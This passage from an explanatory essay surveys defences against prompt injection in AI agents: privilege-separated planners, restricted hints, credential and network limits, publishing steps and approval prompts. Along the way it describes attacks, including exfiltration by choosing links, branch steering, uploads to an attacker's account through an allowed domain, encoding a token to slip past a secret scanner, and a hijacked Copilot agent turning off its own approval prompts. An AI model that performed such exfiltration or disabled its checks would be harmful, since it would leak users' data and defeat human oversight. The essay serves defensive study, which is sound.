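Costa and colleagues prove that their method stops an agent from copying private data into a place where an attacker can read it, but the agent can still reveal information through its choice of actions. For example, if an agent opens one web page when a patient is ill and another when the patient is well, the owner of the pages learns the diagnosis even though neither address contains it. Preventing such leaks would, in effect, bar the agent from any publicly visible action after it had read something private.

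An attack on Anthropic's Claude shows how much an attacker can learn this way. Willison reported in July 2026 that Claude's tool for opening web pages refused addresses the model had made up, which should have stopped Claude from putting private data in an address. But the tool could follow links on pages it had already opened. Ayush Paul built a site with a link for each letter and claimed that Claude had to follow them to find its user's profile. Claude spelled out the user's name, home city and employer by choosing links. Anthropic has since stopped the tool from following links in pages it fetches.

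### Tasks that the agent can't plan in advance

*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapts CaMeL to agents that use a computer through its screen. The privileged model must plan before the agent reads the screen, so it writes a plan with many branches to cover what might appear there. For example, the plan might be to have a quarantined model check for a cookie banner, close the banner if there is one, and continue. On average, these plans had 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with 5 and 4 in AgentDojo, and roughly half of each plan never ran.

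This design retained up to 57% of the performance of the best ordinary agents on OSWorld, a set of realistic computer tasks. It would probably have prevented the resignation letter, because a plan for an out-of-office reply wouldn't normally include a resignation. But an attacker can still disguise an advertisement as a cookie banner and get the agent to click it. Foerster and colleagues call this "branch steering", because the attacker steers the agent onto a harmful path that was already in the plan. Security policies can do little about it, because the interpreter receives only the position of a click on the screen, which doesn't show whether the click will log the user in or delete a file.

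Fixing a bug is harder still, as the range of possible repairs is much wider. Costa and colleagues provide a way to state the difference. Let $S(d)$ be the set of action sequences that complete a task when the outside data is $d$. The task is "data independent" if at least one sequence works for all the data in $D$ that the agent might encounter:

$$\bigcap_{d \in D} S(d) \neq \varnothing.$$

Forwarding the latest three emails to a colleague is data independent, because the agent can do it without knowing what is in them. Fixing the bug described in an issue is not data independent, because the agent has to read the issue to learn whether it should, for example, restore a missing leap day or repair a crash at startup.

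A CaMeL-style planner could still write a general plan for the calendar bug: fetch the issue, have the quarantined model write a code change, apply it, run the tests and open a pull request. The stranger couldn't add a step to this plan, so control-flow integrity would be preserved. But the quarantined model would write the code after reading the stranger's text, so the code could contain a backdoor as well as the fix. A policy that accepted only trusted data in the code would block every such change. Running the tests would also execute the new code, so the stranger could run commands unless the test machine was isolated.

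Keeping the bug report away from the code-writing model removes that danger, but the model then has to guess what is wrong. Hu and colleagues tried this with GPT-5.2 on 232 real bugs, and it fixed none. An ordinary agent that read the bug reports fixed 61.2%, but it also followed 97.0% of the injected instructions to create or delete a file.

The design in *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025) lets a small amount of information through. A quarantined agent reads the report and passes on only numbers, yes-or-no values and choices from fixed lists. For the calendar bug, it might pass on a category, the file's number and the first and last line numbers of the suspicious code. A second agent looks at that code and writes three possible plans. A judge that has seen the report picks one by number, and a third agent carries it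 out. The agents that write the plans and the code never see the stranger's own words.

In their tests, no attack succeeded on the bug-fixing agent, a shopping agent or a scheduling agent built this way. But a false report can still misdirect the agent, for instance by describing a working security check as the bug. If the agent removes that check, it could harm the developer as much as if it had obeyed a hidden command. Jacob and colleagues exclude misleading reports from the attacks they defend against, because such reports don't change the agent's task.

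Hu and colleagues allow a little free text. Their "Explore Agent" reads the report and watches a "Safe Agent" edit the code. At each step, the Explore Agent can send the Safe Agent a hint of up to 100 characters, which a detector checks first. This system fixed 62.5% of the bugs, slightly more than the ordinary agent, and resisted all the standard injections. It costs about twice as much to run.

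This defence relies on the observation that attacks on the newest models tend to be long. To test the defence, Hu and colleagues optimised short malicious hints and forced the Explore Agent to pass them on. The Safe Agent carried out the attack on 11 of the 232 bugs, or 4.7%. When the researchers ran those 11 cases five more times each, none of the 55 runs succeeded, so they attribute the 11 successful attacks to chance. But even if each run had a 4.7% chance of success, all 55 would fail about 7% of the time. An attacker who can file more issues can also keep trying.

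| What the code-writing model gets | Which guarantee survives | What a false or malicious report can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | The report can't affect the code | Nothing, but the agent fixes no bugs |
| The whole report, within a fixed plan | Nobody can add a step to the plan | Put a backdoor in the code |
| Numbers and fixed choices | The reporter's words don't reach the model | Send the model to the wrong code |
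| Hints of up to 100 characters | None | Mislead the model and occasionally give it an order |

Hu and colleagues' Safe Agent also reads the repository directly, so their design wouldn't stop an injection in a README or someone else's package. None of these designs guarantees that the code is what the developer wanted.

### Limits that ordinary projects can set

A project can limit the damage without rebuilding its agent around two models. The six measures below work best together because each leaves some attacks open.

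| Measure | What it stops | What it doesn't stop | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only credentials | A hijacked agent changing code or other people's issues | Leaks of anything the agent can read | The agent can't label issues or open pull requests by itself |
| Instruction files from the trusted branch only | A pull request that brings rules for its own review | A harmful file that a maintainer has already accepted | The agent can't test a proposed instruction file before the merge |
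| Removal of hidden text | Attacks like issue #28575 | Visible attacks, such as Khan's issue title | Some projects' notes to their own agents disappear |
| Restricted network access | Uploads to the attacker's server, and scripts fetched from it | Misuse of addresses that the agent needs | Somebody has to maintain the list, and new packages may fail to install |
| An isolated machine | Access to the developer's files and accounts | Theft of credentials placed on that machine | Extra setup, and the agent lacks some of the developer's tools |
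| A separate step that publishes output | An agent posting whatever it likes | False answers in the permitted form | A second job, and less freedom in what the agent can write |

Read-only credentials would have protected the code in most of the pipeline attacks, but they wouldn't have stopped GitLost, so the agent's read access should also be limited to what its task requires. For coding agents that must have cloud keys, Willison recommends keys to test accounts with a strict spending limit, so that a thief gains little.

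Instruction files are easier to protect because the project's branch already contains the version maintainers accepted. The software can load the file from there and treat the copy in a pull request as ordinary text to review. In GitInject, this would have removed the attack route that succeeded most often.

Network restrictions are weaker than they look when they allow a whole domain. In January 2026, Willison reported an attack on Claude Cowork, an Anthropic agent for office work that could reach only a list of approved domains. The list included Anthropic's own domain, which the agent needed. The attacker's text included a key to the attacker's Anthropic account, and the agent uploaded the user's files to that account. The network filter allowed the upload because the address was permitted, and it had no way to identify whose account was receiving the files. The default list of allowed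 domains for a browser tool in Google's Antigravity, a coding program, included a public service that lets anyone collect the requests sent to it. An attack published in November 2025 used this service to steal cloud keys.

OpenAI offers a stricter limit for ChatGPT called Lockdown Mode, which became available to personal accounts in June 2026. It restricts outgoing requests that could carry private data. An injection can still make ChatGPT's answers wrong, and OpenAI says the mode isn't for everyone because some features work less well. Willison likes it because the limits don't depend on an AI's judgement. He adds that its existence implies that ChatGPT's normal settings don't robustly protect against determined data thieves.

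Running the agent on an isolated machine protects a developer's laptop from attacks like Tenet's or 0DIN's, as long as nobody copies the developer's credentials onto that machine. The isolation must also cover storage. Cline's issue-sorting agent ran on a temporary machine, but it shared a cache with the job that published releases.

A separate publishing step can close several of the remaining gaps. For the calendar project, the first job would run the agent without a GitHub credential that has write access. The agent would choose a label from a fixed list and save it to a file. A second job, with no language model, would check that the label was on the list and add it to the issue. An injection could still make the agent choose the wrong label, but the second job would reject anything not on the list, such as a command, a long answer or a token. If the agent had to write free text, the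 second job could search it for secrets, but Guan got a token past GitHub's scanner by having the agent encode it. A short list of permitted outputs is therefore much safer, though it can't help an agent whose job is to write code.

### Asking a person to approve

If none of these limits suits the task, a developer can have the agent ask the user for approval before it acts. Meta also recommends this when an agent needs all three properties in the company's rule, though it cautions that a user may approve a warning without thinking.

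Anthropic tested such approvals with 1,053 paid developers, according to Willison's account of August 2026. Partway through a coding session, Claude Code requested permission to run a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of the developers refused. Claude Code's auto mode, which screens actions instead of asking the user about each one, would have blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. The participants may have been more careless than they would be with their own company's code, and Anthropic had a product to promote. But even if developers at work were four times as likely to refuse, they would approve almost half of such commands.

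Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on most Claude Code plans from 14 August 2026. It also paid Trajectory Labs to test the mode with 72 injection scenarios that Anthropic hadn't seen. None of 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5. But if repeated attempts at a scenario tend to have the same outcome, the evidence is closer to 72 independent tests, and the true success rate could be as high as about 4%. Willison wants more independent confirmation, and defences with similar records have failed once attackers could adapt to them.

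He also doubts that any auto mode could stop an attack similar to 0DIN's, in which a package's test instructions call for a helper program that steals data. A careful reviewer might approve that request too. Approval prompts also don't help if a hijacked agent can turn them off, as GitHub Copilot could until Microsoft patched the flaw (CVE-2025-53773) in August 2025.

If a maintainer must approve each run of an agent, a contribution that nobody approves gets no automatic review. Isbarov and colleagues therefore treat approval as an alternative to full automation, not as a way to defend it. The maintainer also has to decide before the agent has done any work, so there are no results to inspect.

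Approval should work better when requests are rare and contain the facts that matter. For an email, these are the real recipient, the full text and any attachments, shown by the mail software rather than summarised by the agent. Labels like those in FIDES could help make requests both rarer and more informative. The software could ask only when untrusted data was about to affect an important action, and could tell the user if the recipient's address came from a stranger's message. For a coding agent, it could show who wrote the issue or comment that contained the command. The developer would then know whom they were trusting, but would still have to check what the command did.
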